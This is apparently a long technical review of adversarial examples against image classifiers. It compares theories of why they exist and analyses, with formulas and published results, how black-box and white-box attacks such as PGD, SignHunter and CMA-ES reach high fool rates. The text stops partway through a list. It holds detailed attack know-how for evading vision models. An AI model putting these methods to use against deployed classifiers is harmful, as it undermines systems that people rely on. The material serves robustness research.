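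Conversely, Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to discourage the network from relying on non-robust features. Balanced accuracy fell by between 2 and 12 percentage points across the five collections, including from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. But the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the ordinary networks kept almost none. On most collections, they were also much more accurate than the ordinary networks when the test images were blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. Non-robust features are therefore useful mainly when new images match the training images in source and condition.

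These experiments used one type of network and 32-by-32-pixel images, so they can't show how much of a large ImageNet model's vulnerability comes from non-robust features. They do make it hard to believe that adversarial perturbations reflect only overfitting, because perturbations from a network that had overfitted to noise would do little to help another network classify new images.

Salvatore and colleagues object that the explanation is incomplete. In their measurements, described below, robust and undefended networks differ in the whole set of inputs they assign to a class, which is a larger difference than one would expect if the robust networks had only stopped using certain features. Others accept the experiment but explain its result geometrically.

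### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the observation that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. They lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the image manifold. The classifier is trained only on images from this surface, so its decision boundary can take almost any shape elsewhere.

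Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on clusters of two classes scattered across a flat sheet at mid-height in a cube, with the sheet representing the manifold. The decision boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet, dipping slightly below one class and rising slightly above the other, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one would expect.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. In the first few passes through the data, called the clinging phase, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold. It then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold make this easier, because they let the network reach high confidence with only a shallow dimple.

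In this model, an adversarial perturbation moves a cat image a tiny distance straight down through the boundary. The nearest real image of guacamole is far away across the sheet, which would explain why the perturbation looks like noise and not like guacamole.

The model also gives another reading of the experiment with wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance s below the cats and s above the guacamoles. The attack pushes each cat down by 2s and each guacamole up by 2s, and the experimenter swaps their labels. A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles. If it again keeps a distance of s, its boundary ends up where the first one was, so it labels ordinary cats and guacamoles correctly. Shamir and colleagues say that this reading doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues.

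For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They then restricted PGD to moving along the manifold. The resulting adversarial examples were 3.6 to 6.2 times as far from the original image, in ℓ2 distance, as those from an unrestricted attack. Restricting the attack to directions perpendicular to the manifold increased the distance by only 1% to 3% over the unrestricted attack.

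These results fit the model, but they would also appear if the gradient's direction were random relative to the manifold. With n pixel values and a k-dimensional manifold, a random gradient has only √(k/n) of its length along the manifold, so an attack restricted to the manifold would have to go √(n/k) times as far. The table compares this predicted distance ratio with the measured one.

| Images | n | k | Measured increase in distance | Increase for a random gradient |
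| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 gradients favour the perpendicular directions more than expected by chance. When Shamir and colleagues measured the angle directly, they likewise found that perturbations on MNIST and ImageNet had a larger component along the manifold than random vectors would. These experiments are evidence against the vertical-wall picture, in which the gradient would lie along the manifold, but they don't show that the boundary follows the manifold closely. The autoencoder also only roughly approximates the true manifold, and Shamir and colleagues note that its version may have too many dimensions.

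As further evidence, they measured the average boundary distance while a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. It dropped within the first few passes through the training set and then fluctuated without falling further, consistent with the two phases. Mickisch and colleagues, however, saw the distance jump at first and then keep falling, so the sequence of phases may depend on the network and the data.

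### Concentration of measure

Other explanations rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces rather than on training. In a space with many dimensions, almost all the volume of a region lies near its edge. The outermost 1% of a disc's radius contains 2% of its area. For a ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 63% of the volume in 100 dimensions and nearly all of it in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Mathematicians call this kind of effect concentration of measure. If a classifier divides a high-dimensional space into a few large regions, a randomly chosen point is very likely to be close to a boundary, wherever the boundaries are.

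*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) summarizes two theorems from 2018 about when classifiers must have adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues showed that any classifier on the cube of possible images has adversarial examples if the perturbation is strong enough. Fawzi and colleagues showed that any classifier is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations when the data lie on a high-dimensional sphere.

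The theorems concern typical points of a region, and photographs may not be typical. Photographs of cats could be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network labels "cat". If they were all far from the region's edge, the theorems would still hold for most points of the region but would not apply to photographs. Shamir and colleagues raised this objection in a 2019 paper. They also objected that the arguments assume each class takes up a large share of the space, and that they explain only untargeted attacks, since a point near the edge of its region probably has just one other class nearby.

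The boundary of Yang and colleagues' nearest-image classifier stays well away from every known image, so high dimension alone can't force a boundary to run close to natural images.

Attackers also succeed with much smaller changes than the theorems require. When the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, Shafahi and colleagues' result guarantees an adversarial example after roughly √n changes, which is a few dozen for a CIFAR-10 image. Su and colleagues had already fooled a deep network on most CIFAR-10 test images by changing a single pixel.

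### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute the boundary's closeness to high dimension, but they focus on the dimension of a set that training can change. In March 2026 they proposed measuring a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which is the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class (with a probability above 0.9, for CIFAR-10 networks).

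To draw samples from this set, they start from an image of pure random noise and change it by following the gradient until the network is 90% sure that it shows, for example, a cat. They repeat this up to a million times with new noise and measure how many dimensions the results spread over. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

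Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. The inputs that an undefended WideResNet-28-10 confidently assigns to one class have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. The gap is wider for larger images. For an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ratio for such inputs is above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, while real photographs of one class have a ratio of about 20.

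The results for CLIP are just as extreme. Real photographs typically get a match score of about 0.3 for a simple caption. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6 and found a participation ratio above 135,000, and the images looked like noise. The ratio was about the same for a caption made of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the inputs that a network calls "cat" spread over nearly every dimension, they fill much of the space, and any picture of a dog should be close to some of them. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that treats the class region as an ellipsoid. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's own dimension rises from near zero to 3,072. The toy model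 gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, whereas Paiton and colleagues found nearly all CIFAR-10 images within 0.25 of the boundary.

The prediction is that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 0% to above 70%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and manifold dimension. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was still between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. In the most robust networks it averaged about 250, still about 25 times the figure for real images. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

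Nearly all of the samples looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. Its participation ratios for these three classes were between 80 and 140, lower than for any of its other classes.

Salvatore and colleagues draw their samples by starting from random noise, which calls for caution about cause and effect. Random noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If an undefended network needs only a tiny change to become confident that noise is a cat, the sample is still almost pure noise, so its participation ratio has to be high. A more robust network needs larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The study did find that the distance from the starting noise to the perceptual manifold shrinks towards zero as the participation ratio rises. A high ratio may therefore be partly a result of a nearby boundary and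 not a separate cause of it. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold, so the comparison can't show whether lowering the dimension directly would make a network robust.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

Most of these explanations can be true together. The linear account gives the approximate distance to the boundary for any classifier with a given margin and gradient, whatever made the gradient steep. Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold both put the excess gradient in directions in which natural images hardly vary. Shamir and colleagues (2021) report that their two-dimensional experiment shows tilting when zoomed in between two data points, and they suggest that non-robust features are another name for the directions off the manifold. Small changes would also be enough to make a network with such gradients confident about noise,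 as Salvatore and colleagues observed.

The explanations differ most on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. If overfitting tilts the boundary, better regularization should move it away from the images without reducing accuracy. If the classifier relies on faint but useful features, removing them will make it less accurate. The accuracy losses in the medical experiments and CLIP's 13-point drop after adversarial training favour the useful-features explanation over overfitting, though not conclusively, since adversarial training may reduce accuracy for other reasons. The dimpled manifold model also predicts a loss, because deeper dimples force the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes.

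According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training makes a network rely on different features, whereas Shamir and colleagues hold that it leaves the boundary roughly where it was and deepens the dimples. Adversarially trained networks perform better on blurred and compressed medical images, which fits a change of features. The result is also consistent with deeper dimples, since these should protect against many small disturbances that move an image off the manifold.

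Concentration of measure is the only one of these explanations that predicts that every classifier of certain kinds of data must be vulnerable, regardless of training. For natural images, the wide gaps between classes suggest that no such limit applies at budgets of one or two pixel-value steps. Adversarially trained networks provide further evidence, since the defended Swin-B classifier keeps most of its accuracy under attack at 4/255.

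## How little an attack has to get right

An attack succeeds on an image if a single allowed perturbation makes the classifier mislabel it. Failed attempts don't count against the attack, and any wrong class is enough if the attack is untargeted. The fool rate can therefore be high even when the classifier withstands nearly every perturbation within the budget.

Suppose an attacker tries perturbations at random and each has probability p of changing the label. All of N independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

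1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.002, the chance that at least one of 2,000 tries succeeds is about 98%. Some images have a p of this size. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane whose label changed under 4 of 2,000 large random perturbations, and a picture of a cat whose label changed under 83. For the cat, 17 tries give a better than even chance of changing the label.

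### Why random perturbations usually fail

For most images, p is far too small for repetition to help. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to move each pixel value up or down by ε. About half of these moves lower the margin and half raise it, so their effects mostly cancel. Under the linear approximation, the net change in the margin has a typical size (standard deviation) of ε‖g‖₂, while the best pattern lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁.

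If the gradient entries follow a bell curve around zero, and d is the number of pixel values, then

‖g‖₁ ÷ ‖g‖₂ ≈ √(2d/π).

For a 224-by-224 photograph, d is 150,528 and the ratio is about 310, so a random pattern typically moves the margin 1/310 as far as the best pattern, and half the time in the wrong direction. The ratio is smaller if a few large entries dominate the gradient. In the earlier example of a photograph with a margin of 5, the best pattern at 1/255 lowers the margin by 5.9, while a random pattern typically changes it by about 0.02.

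An attacker can try many random patterns and keep the best one, but the best result improves slowly with more tries. The best of 2,000 usually changes the margin by about 3.4 times the typical amount, which is 1/90 of the largest attainable change. The best of a million changes it by about 4.9 times the typical amount, or 1/64 of the largest attainable change. Trying random patterns therefore works only on images that are extremely close to the decision boundary compared with the budget.

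Sutton and colleagues measured this difference between random and chosen perturbations. They used 20,480 ImageNet photographs and two undefended networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. For each correctly labelled image, they computed the loss gradient once, moved the image along it by 256 evenly spaced ℓ2 lengths up to 5, and recorded the shortest length that changed the label. For each image whose label changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the recorded length. They did the same for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with small networks that each told two classes apart.

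| Test images | Values per image | Fool rate of the gradient attack | Share of those fooled by any of 2,000 random perturbations: 2 times the length | 5 times | 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes (median pair) | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Traffic signs, pairs of classes (median pair) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
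| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

A gradient perturbation changed the cat's label without moving any pixel value by more than 0.19. The random perturbations of the same picture were ten times as long and moved some values by more than 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white, but about 96% of them left the label unchanged.

A theorem in the same paper gives a limit for a flat boundary. If the boundary is at ℓ2 distance r from an image with n values, and the attacker draws perturbations evenly from a ball of radius R, each one succeeds with a probability of at most

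½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

With R ten times r, the limit is about one in ten million for CIFAR-10 and below 10⁻³²⁸ for ImageNet. The measured success rates are far higher. One likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per image, so the recorded lengths overestimate the true distances to the boundary. An overestimate of about 60% would explain the CIFAR-10 result. On ImageNet, the overestimate would have to be about elevenfold for the few images on which random noise fooled the classifier. That is possible if those images lay almost on the boundary, because the attack tested no length shorter than about 0.02. A curved boundary could also have raised the success rates.

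Sutton and colleagues also work out when random noise succeeds. They model two classes as the two halves of a ball, with the decision boundary between the flat faces. In n dimensions, most points of a half-ball lie within roughly 1/√n of the flat face, and random noise of length R moves a point about R/√n towards or away from it. Both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, so noise changes the labels of a steady share of the points in any number of dimensions. If a fixed gap separates the halves, the noise soon becomes too small to cross it as n grows, and the share drops exponentially. A small distance between the images and the boundary is therefore enough to keep random testing from revealing the weakness.

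Training on noisy images did not reliably remove the weakness either. When the researchers added noise of up to the full pixel range during training, the accuracy of a network distinguishing automobiles from birds fell from 96.65% to 88.40% on new images, and the gradient attack's fool rate rose from 86.08% to 98.81%. For a network distinguishing aeroplanes from automobiles, the fool rate fell from 86.88% to 74.40%, but accuracy also fell by 12 percentage points.

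### How many signs must be right

An attacker with even a rough idea of the gradient does much better than chance. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by ε and picks the right direction for a share q of them, and that large and small gradient entries are equally likely to get the right sign. The right choices lower the margin by about εq‖g‖₁, and the wrong ones raise it by ε(1 − q)‖g‖₁. The expected net reduction is

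ε(2q − 1)‖g‖₁.

The attack succeeds if this is at least the margin m. Since the boundary distance ε* is approximately m ÷ ‖g‖₁, the condition becomes

q ≥ ½ (1 + ε*/ε).

If the budget equals the boundary distance, every sign must be right. With a budget of twice the boundary distance, 75% is enough, and with ten times, 55%, so the attacker can get about 67,700 of the 150,528 signs wrong. The attacker still needs a little information about the gradient, because random guessing won't reach 55%. The share of signs it gets right, weighted by gradient size, typically differs from 50% by only about 0.16 percentage points.

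In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how many of the gradient's signs an attack needs to get right. They applied the fast gradient sign method to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05, but used the correct sign for only some of the pixel values and chose the rest by coin toss. When a random 20% were set correctly, about 60% were right overall, since half of the remaining 80% were right by chance. The classifier was wrong on more than 60% of the images under this attack.

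That count seems to include photographs that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. If it had labelled 79% of them correctly, as a similar classifier did in a later repeat of the experiment, the fool rate was about one half. The formula gives a similar figure. With q at 60%, the attack achieves a fifth of the attainable margin change, the same as perfect signs would achieve with a budget of 0.01. It should therefore fool the images within about 2.6 pixel-value steps of the boundary, and the median distance for an undefended ResNet-50 is at most three steps.

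Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*. They counted only correctly labelled images, 792 out of 1,000 for ImageNet, and added classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they correctly set the signs of the 30% of values with the largest gradient entries and set the rest at random, the classifiers mislabelled about 70% of the images in each of the three datasets.

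Overall, 65% of the signs were right in that experiment, but the formula understates the attack's effect because the right signs were on the largest gradient entries. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% make up 58% of ‖g‖₁, so the attack achieves 58% of the attainable change, not the 30% the formula gives. Perfect signs would achieve the same change with a budget of 0.029, or more than seven pixel-value steps. PGD fooled CLIP on nearly every image with a budget of one step, so if the margin were linear over that range, the fool rate should be above 70%. A single large move probably wastes much of its budget because the gradient changes along the way.

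### Keeping partial gains

In a black-box attack, the attacker can't look up any signs but can test them with queries. In one simple method, they start with a random pattern of +ε and −ε and divide the pixel values into B blocks. For each block in turn, they reverse all of its signs, submit the image, and keep the reversal if it lowers the margin.

Each block of a random pattern raises or lowers the margin by a small random amount. Testing each block with one query lets the attacker make every change favourable, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, testing B blocks achieves an expected √(B/d) of the attainable margin change. The attack needs a share of at least ε*/ε, so it has to test about d(ε*/ε)² blocks.

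The table compares this method with blind guessing for a 224-by-224 photograph, using the linear approximation.

| Budget ÷ boundary distance | Share of signs that must be right | Blocks to test | Chance that one random pattern succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 150,528 | below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 75% | 37,632 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 55% | 1,505 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 50.5% | 15 | about 0.001 |

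At ten times the boundary distance, blind guessing is hopeless, while about 1,500 tests are enough for an attacker who keeps each small gain.

SignHunter, an attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, starts with a pattern of signs that determines whether each pixel value is raised or lowered. It tries reversing the whole pattern, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. After each reversal, it keeps whichever version gives the higher loss. They prove that, if the loss is close to linear, SignHunter does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method after a number of queries between two and four times the number of pixel values. In practice it usually needs far fewer. On MNIST, with a large budget of 0.3, it fooled an undefended classifier on every image after an average of 12 queries, although there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sign patterns.

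Other attacks estimate the gradient itself. The most direct way is to change one pixel value at a time and measure how much the loss changes, but Ilyas and colleagues note that this takes 268,204 queries for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose input has 268,203 values. An attacker can use fewer queries by measuring the slope along random directions, each of which changes all the values at once, and combining the results into an estimate. Ilyas and colleagues prove that an existing method of this kind, natural evolution strategies (NES), is close to the best possible if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

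Attackers know something about the gradient in advance. It changes little from one step of an attack to the next. The cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries. Ilyas and colleagues built an attack that uses both facts. With an ℓ∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries per image, it failed on 4.6% of the images and used 1,117 queries on average when it succeeded, compared with 22.2% and 1,735 for NES.

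### Random search and guided search compared

In *Yet Another But More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) compared blind and guided searches under the same conditions. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs that an undefended Inception-v3 labelled correctly, set ε to 0.05, and allowed 10,000 queries per image. The attacker saw the logits but not the gradient. Every search applied the same change to all the pixels in a tile. This leaves fewer independent values to cancel out, so a random perturbation is much more likely to succeed than in the table above.

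Their random search drew a new perturbation for each query and learned nothing from the failures. The other methods used the results of earlier queries. The simplest, the (1+1) evolution strategy, keeps one current perturbation and works as follows:

1. Add a random change to the current perturbation and submit the image.
2. If the loss is at least as high as before, keep the change and double the size of the next one.
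3. If the loss is lower, discard the change and make the next one 16% smaller.

Four failures in a row undo the effect of one success on the step size, so it settles where about one change in five is an improvement. Meunier and his co-authors tried drawing the random changes from a bell curve and from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values more often. Their most successful method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), tests a group of perturbations at a time, moves towards the best ones, and learns which combinations of changes tend to work well together.

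| Search method | Fool rate | Median queries | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell's method | 7.3% | 4,076 | 4,578 |
| Random search | 38.2% | 5 | 527 |
| (1+1) strategy, bell curve | 92.8% | 66 | 661 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy | 97.3% | 63 | 510 |
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 259 | 630 |

These figures are for the finer of two tile sizes. Random search did almost the same with the coarser tiles, with a fool rate of 37.9%, a median of 6 queries and an average of 568. The query counts must cover only successful attacks, because random search failed on about 62% of the images after 10,000 queries each, which would put its average over all images above 6,000.

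CMA-ES used the same budget and the same tiles as random search, so at least 61% of the images had an adversarial perturbation that 10,000 random tries missed. Powell's method, like CMA-ES, uses earlier results, but it did worse than random search. Meunier and colleagues attribute this to its start-up phase, which takes longer with more variables and varies the perturbations less.

The gap between random search's median and average query counts shows how much p, the chance that a single query succeeds, differs between images. If p were the same for every image, a median of 6 queries would imply a p of about 0.11 and an average of about 9 queries, and the attack would succeed on more than 99.99% of images within 100 queries. Instead, it succeeded on about 19% of all the images within 6 queries and on another 19% during the remaining 9,994, and it failed on the rest. With p = 0.0003, an image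 has only a 5% chance of still being classified correctly after 10,000 queries, so p was probably lower than that for most of the images on which the attack failed.

Modest differences between images can produce such a wide range. Suppose the effect of a random perturbation on the margin follows a bell curve. An image with p = 0.11 then has a margin of about 1.2 times the typical effect. An image with three times that margin and the same gradient has a p of about 0.0001, roughly a thousandth as large. A guided search depends much less on such differences, because its gains build up over many queries.

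### Any wrong class or a particular one

Each query produces exactly one top class, so an untargeted attack's probability p of success per query is the sum of the probabilities of hitting each of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes. The probability of hitting a randomly chosen target class is p/999 on average, so blind search would need, on average, at least about a thousand times as many tries to reach it.

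The difference is smaller for guided search. Meunier and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 correctly labelled images, using the same classifier, budget and tiles. They chose each target at random from the wrong classes and raised the limit to 100,000 queries.

| Search method | Untargeted: success rate | Untargeted: average queries | Targeted: success rate | Targeted: average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
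| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 100% | 6,662 |
| CMA-ES, simplified to adjust each variable separately | 98.7% | 623 | 94.0% | 6,768 |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy | 97.3% | 510 | 83.2% | 9,789 |

CMA-ES needed 10.6 times as many queries on average for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones. The different query limits exaggerate this ratio a little, because the untargeted average leaves out the 0.8% of images that CMA-ES had not fooled the classifier on after 10,000 queries. Even if each of those had taken 100,000 queries, the untargeted average would be about 1,425, less than a quarter of the targeted average.

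The sign formula helps to explain why targeted attacks need more queries. An untargeted attack can aim for the closest wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach a specific class that is usually further away. If the closest class is a tenth of the budget away and the target is half the budget away, the share of signs that must be right rises from 55% to 75%, and the block method needs 25 times as many tests. The need for more correct signs also fits the drop in the (1+1) strategy's success rate from 97.3% to 83.2%, despite the higher query limit. That strategy draws its changes without learning which combinations work, whereas CMA-ES adapts to them and reached every target.

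## How the fool rate changes with the size of the budget

A larger budget helps an attacker in three ways. More images are within the budget's distance of a decision boundary, the attack can be less accurate on each image, and a black-box attack needs fewer queries.

If an image's boundary distance is 0.008, about two steps of an 8-bit pixel value, no attack can succeed at ε = 0.005. At 0.01, an attack that moves every pixel value by ε has to get 90% of the signs right, according to the formula in the previous section. At 0.05, 58% is enough. The block method needs 25 times fewer tests at 0.05 than at 0.01, because the number of tests is proportional to (ε*/ε)².

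A real attack fails on some images even when a perturbation within the budget would fool the classifier. A larger budget can therefore raise the measured fool rate both by adding images for which such a perturbation exists and by letting the attack succeed on some of the images it missed before.

### Why the volume of the allowed set says little

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the allowed perturbations of an image with d values fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 2ε and a volume of (2ε)^d. The input of Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the volume by 5^268,203, a number with about 187,000 digits.

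The enormous growth in the cube's volume has little to do with the fool rate, which depends on whether the cube contains at least one perturbation that works. Under the linear approximation, the best perturbation is at a corner of the cube and lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, so five times the budget lowers it only five times as much. If the smaller cube already contained a successful perturbation, the extra volume doesn't raise the fool rate.

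A large volume of allowed perturbations doesn't make successful ones common. Random sign patterns almost always fail even at ten times the boundary distance, as the previous section explained.

### Three budgets on Inception-v3

Meunier and colleagues also ran their black-box attacks on Inception-v3 at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, with the same limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table compares the CMA-ES results at these budgets with those at 0.05. The last column includes failed attacks, counted as 10,000 queries each.

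| ε | Pixel-value steps | Fool rate | Median queries, successes only | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 80.4% | 1,107 | 1,921 | about 3,500 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 96.7% | 404 | 911 | about 1,210 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 99.2% | 259 | 630 | about 705 |

Increasing the budget fivefold added only 19 percentage points to the fool rate, because the attack already succeeded on most images at the smaller budget of 0.01. The larger budget cut the failure rate from 19.6% to 0.8%, a reduction of about 96%.

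At 0.01, the attack probably failed on some images that could have been changed to fool the classifier within that budget. Meunier and colleagues compared six attacks, whose fool rates differed by up to nine points at 0.01, the smallest budget (71.3% to 80.4%), but only four at 0.05, the largest (95.1% to 99.2%). White-box attacks also fool other undefended classifiers on nearly every image at less than half the smallest budget. Inception-v3 may be somewhat more robust than those classifiers, but CMA-ES was also limited because it had to work without gradients and apply the same change to whole tiles.

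The median number of queries for CMA-ES fell by a factor of 4.3, far less than the factor of 25 that the block method would predict. One reason is that the medians leave out failures, so the median at 0.05 includes difficult images that were excluded at 0.01. CMA-ES probably also spends many queries learning which changes work together, whatever the budget. The median for a simpler version, which only chooses between +ε and −ε for each tile and color, fell from 849 to 38, a factor of 22, which is closer to the prediction.

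At a budget of 0.05, fool rates no longer distinguish undefended classifiers well. CMA-ES reached 100% on ResNet-50, 99.9% on VGG-16 and 99.2% on Inception-v3. The query counts differed more, with medians of 143, 107 and 259 respectively.

### White-box attacks on current models

White-box attacks succeed on most images at such small budgets that researchers have to use budgets smaller than one pixel-value step to see the lower part of the curve. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 undefended image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. The encoders included convolutional networks such as ResNets, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and CLIP encoders. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier on 100 ImageNet classes. They tried ℓ∞ budgets from 0.25/255 to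 1/255 and chose 0.375/255 so that enough images would survive a ten-step attack to allow a comparison.

The main experiments used an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, this budget changes each color value by only 0.16 on the 0–255 scale. Ten-step PGD fooled the classifier built on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, on 39.9% of the images, and 200-step PGD fooled it on 91.6%. The extra steps raised the fool rate by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 encoders, but by only 2.0 points for the transformer DINO ViT-S/16. For two CLIP encoders built on ResNets, the fool rate was already above 95% after 50 steps.

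These figures slightly understate the fool rates because Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the class originally ranked second overtook the correct one. They describe the results at an ℓ2 budget of 0.40 as saturated because most encoders fail at that budget.

At budgets of whole steps (1/255 each), fool rates are close to 100%. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measured an average accuracy of 0.07% for undefended CLIP across 12 image collections, using ten-step PGD at 4/255. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on two face-recognition networks at ε = 0.031, just under eight steps. Both fell from at least 95% accuracy to zero. AutoAttack's query-based black-box attack alone left accuracy at 0.2% for one network and zero for the other.

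| Undefended classifier | Budget | Attack | Fool rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, 100 ImageNet classes | ℓ2, 0.25 | PGD, 10 steps | at least 39.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16, 100 ImageNet classes | ℓ2, 0.25 | PGD, 200 steps | at least 91.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | above 99.9% | *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* |
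| ResNet-152, faces | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 100% | *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* |
| ResNet-18, faces | 0.031 | AutoAttack | 100% | *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* |

The rows come from different models and images, so they don't form a single curve. But they suggest that, for many undefended classifiers, most of the increase in fool rate happens at budgets below one pixel-value step. Above that, a nearly flat curve is expected if the fool rate is already close to 100%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also reports flat curves at lower fool rates, which can be a sign of miscounting, as a later section explains.

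### A gentler curve from a one-step attack

Some published curves fall much more slowly. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal, then attacked 150 test images with the fast gradient sign method.

Gabriel and Yusuf describe ε = 0.021 as a change of 2.1% of the intensity range. But they normalized the images before passing them to the attack software, so the attack probably changed the original pixels by only about 0.0047, or 1.2 steps. The second column of the table uses this conversion. The fool rates are based on the assumption that the attack never corrected an image the network had misclassified.

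| ε | Probable change in pixel-value steps | Accuracy | Fool rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 89.3% | – |
| 0.021 | 1.2 | 62.0% | 31% |
| 0.043 | 2.5 | 64.0% | 28% |
| 0.064 | 3.7 | 60.0% | 33% |
| 0.086 | 4.9 | 54.0% | 40% |
| 0.107 | 6.1 | 52.0% | 42% |
| 0.150 | 8.6 | 43.3% | 51% |
| 0.214 | 12.3 | 38.0% | 57% |
| 0.300 | 17.2 | 34.7% | 61% |

Gabriel and Yusuf describe the decline in accuracy as monotonic, but the classifier gets three more images right in the third row than in the second. That is only a small difference. Still, a perfect attack's fool rate could not drop as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 0.021 is also allowed at 0.043.

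A one-step attack doesn't have this guarantee, because it always uses the whole budget. In the earlier curved example, a move of size t leaves a margin of 0.04 − 5t + 100t² and reaches the boundary at t = 0.01. With ε = 0.02, a single step leaves a margin of −0.02 and succeeds. With ε = 0.05, a single step in the same direction crosses the wrong class's region and ends where the margin is 0.04 again, so it fails. PGD can stop partway and succeed at both budgets.

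*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of reversal on a larger scale. The network it studies rates how confident an observer would be of seeing a small object in a CT scan, from 0 to 3. The one-step attack's success rate climbed to about 75% at budgets between roughly 0.002 and 0.05, and dropped at budgets above about 0.2, which severely distort the image.

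Huang and colleagues provide a way to separate an image's distance from the attack's weakness. They divide every change in the margin by the attainable margin change and define three quantities:

- The slack, λ, is the margin divided by the attainable change. For an ℓ∞ budget, this equals ε*/ε, the estimated boundary distance divided by the budget.
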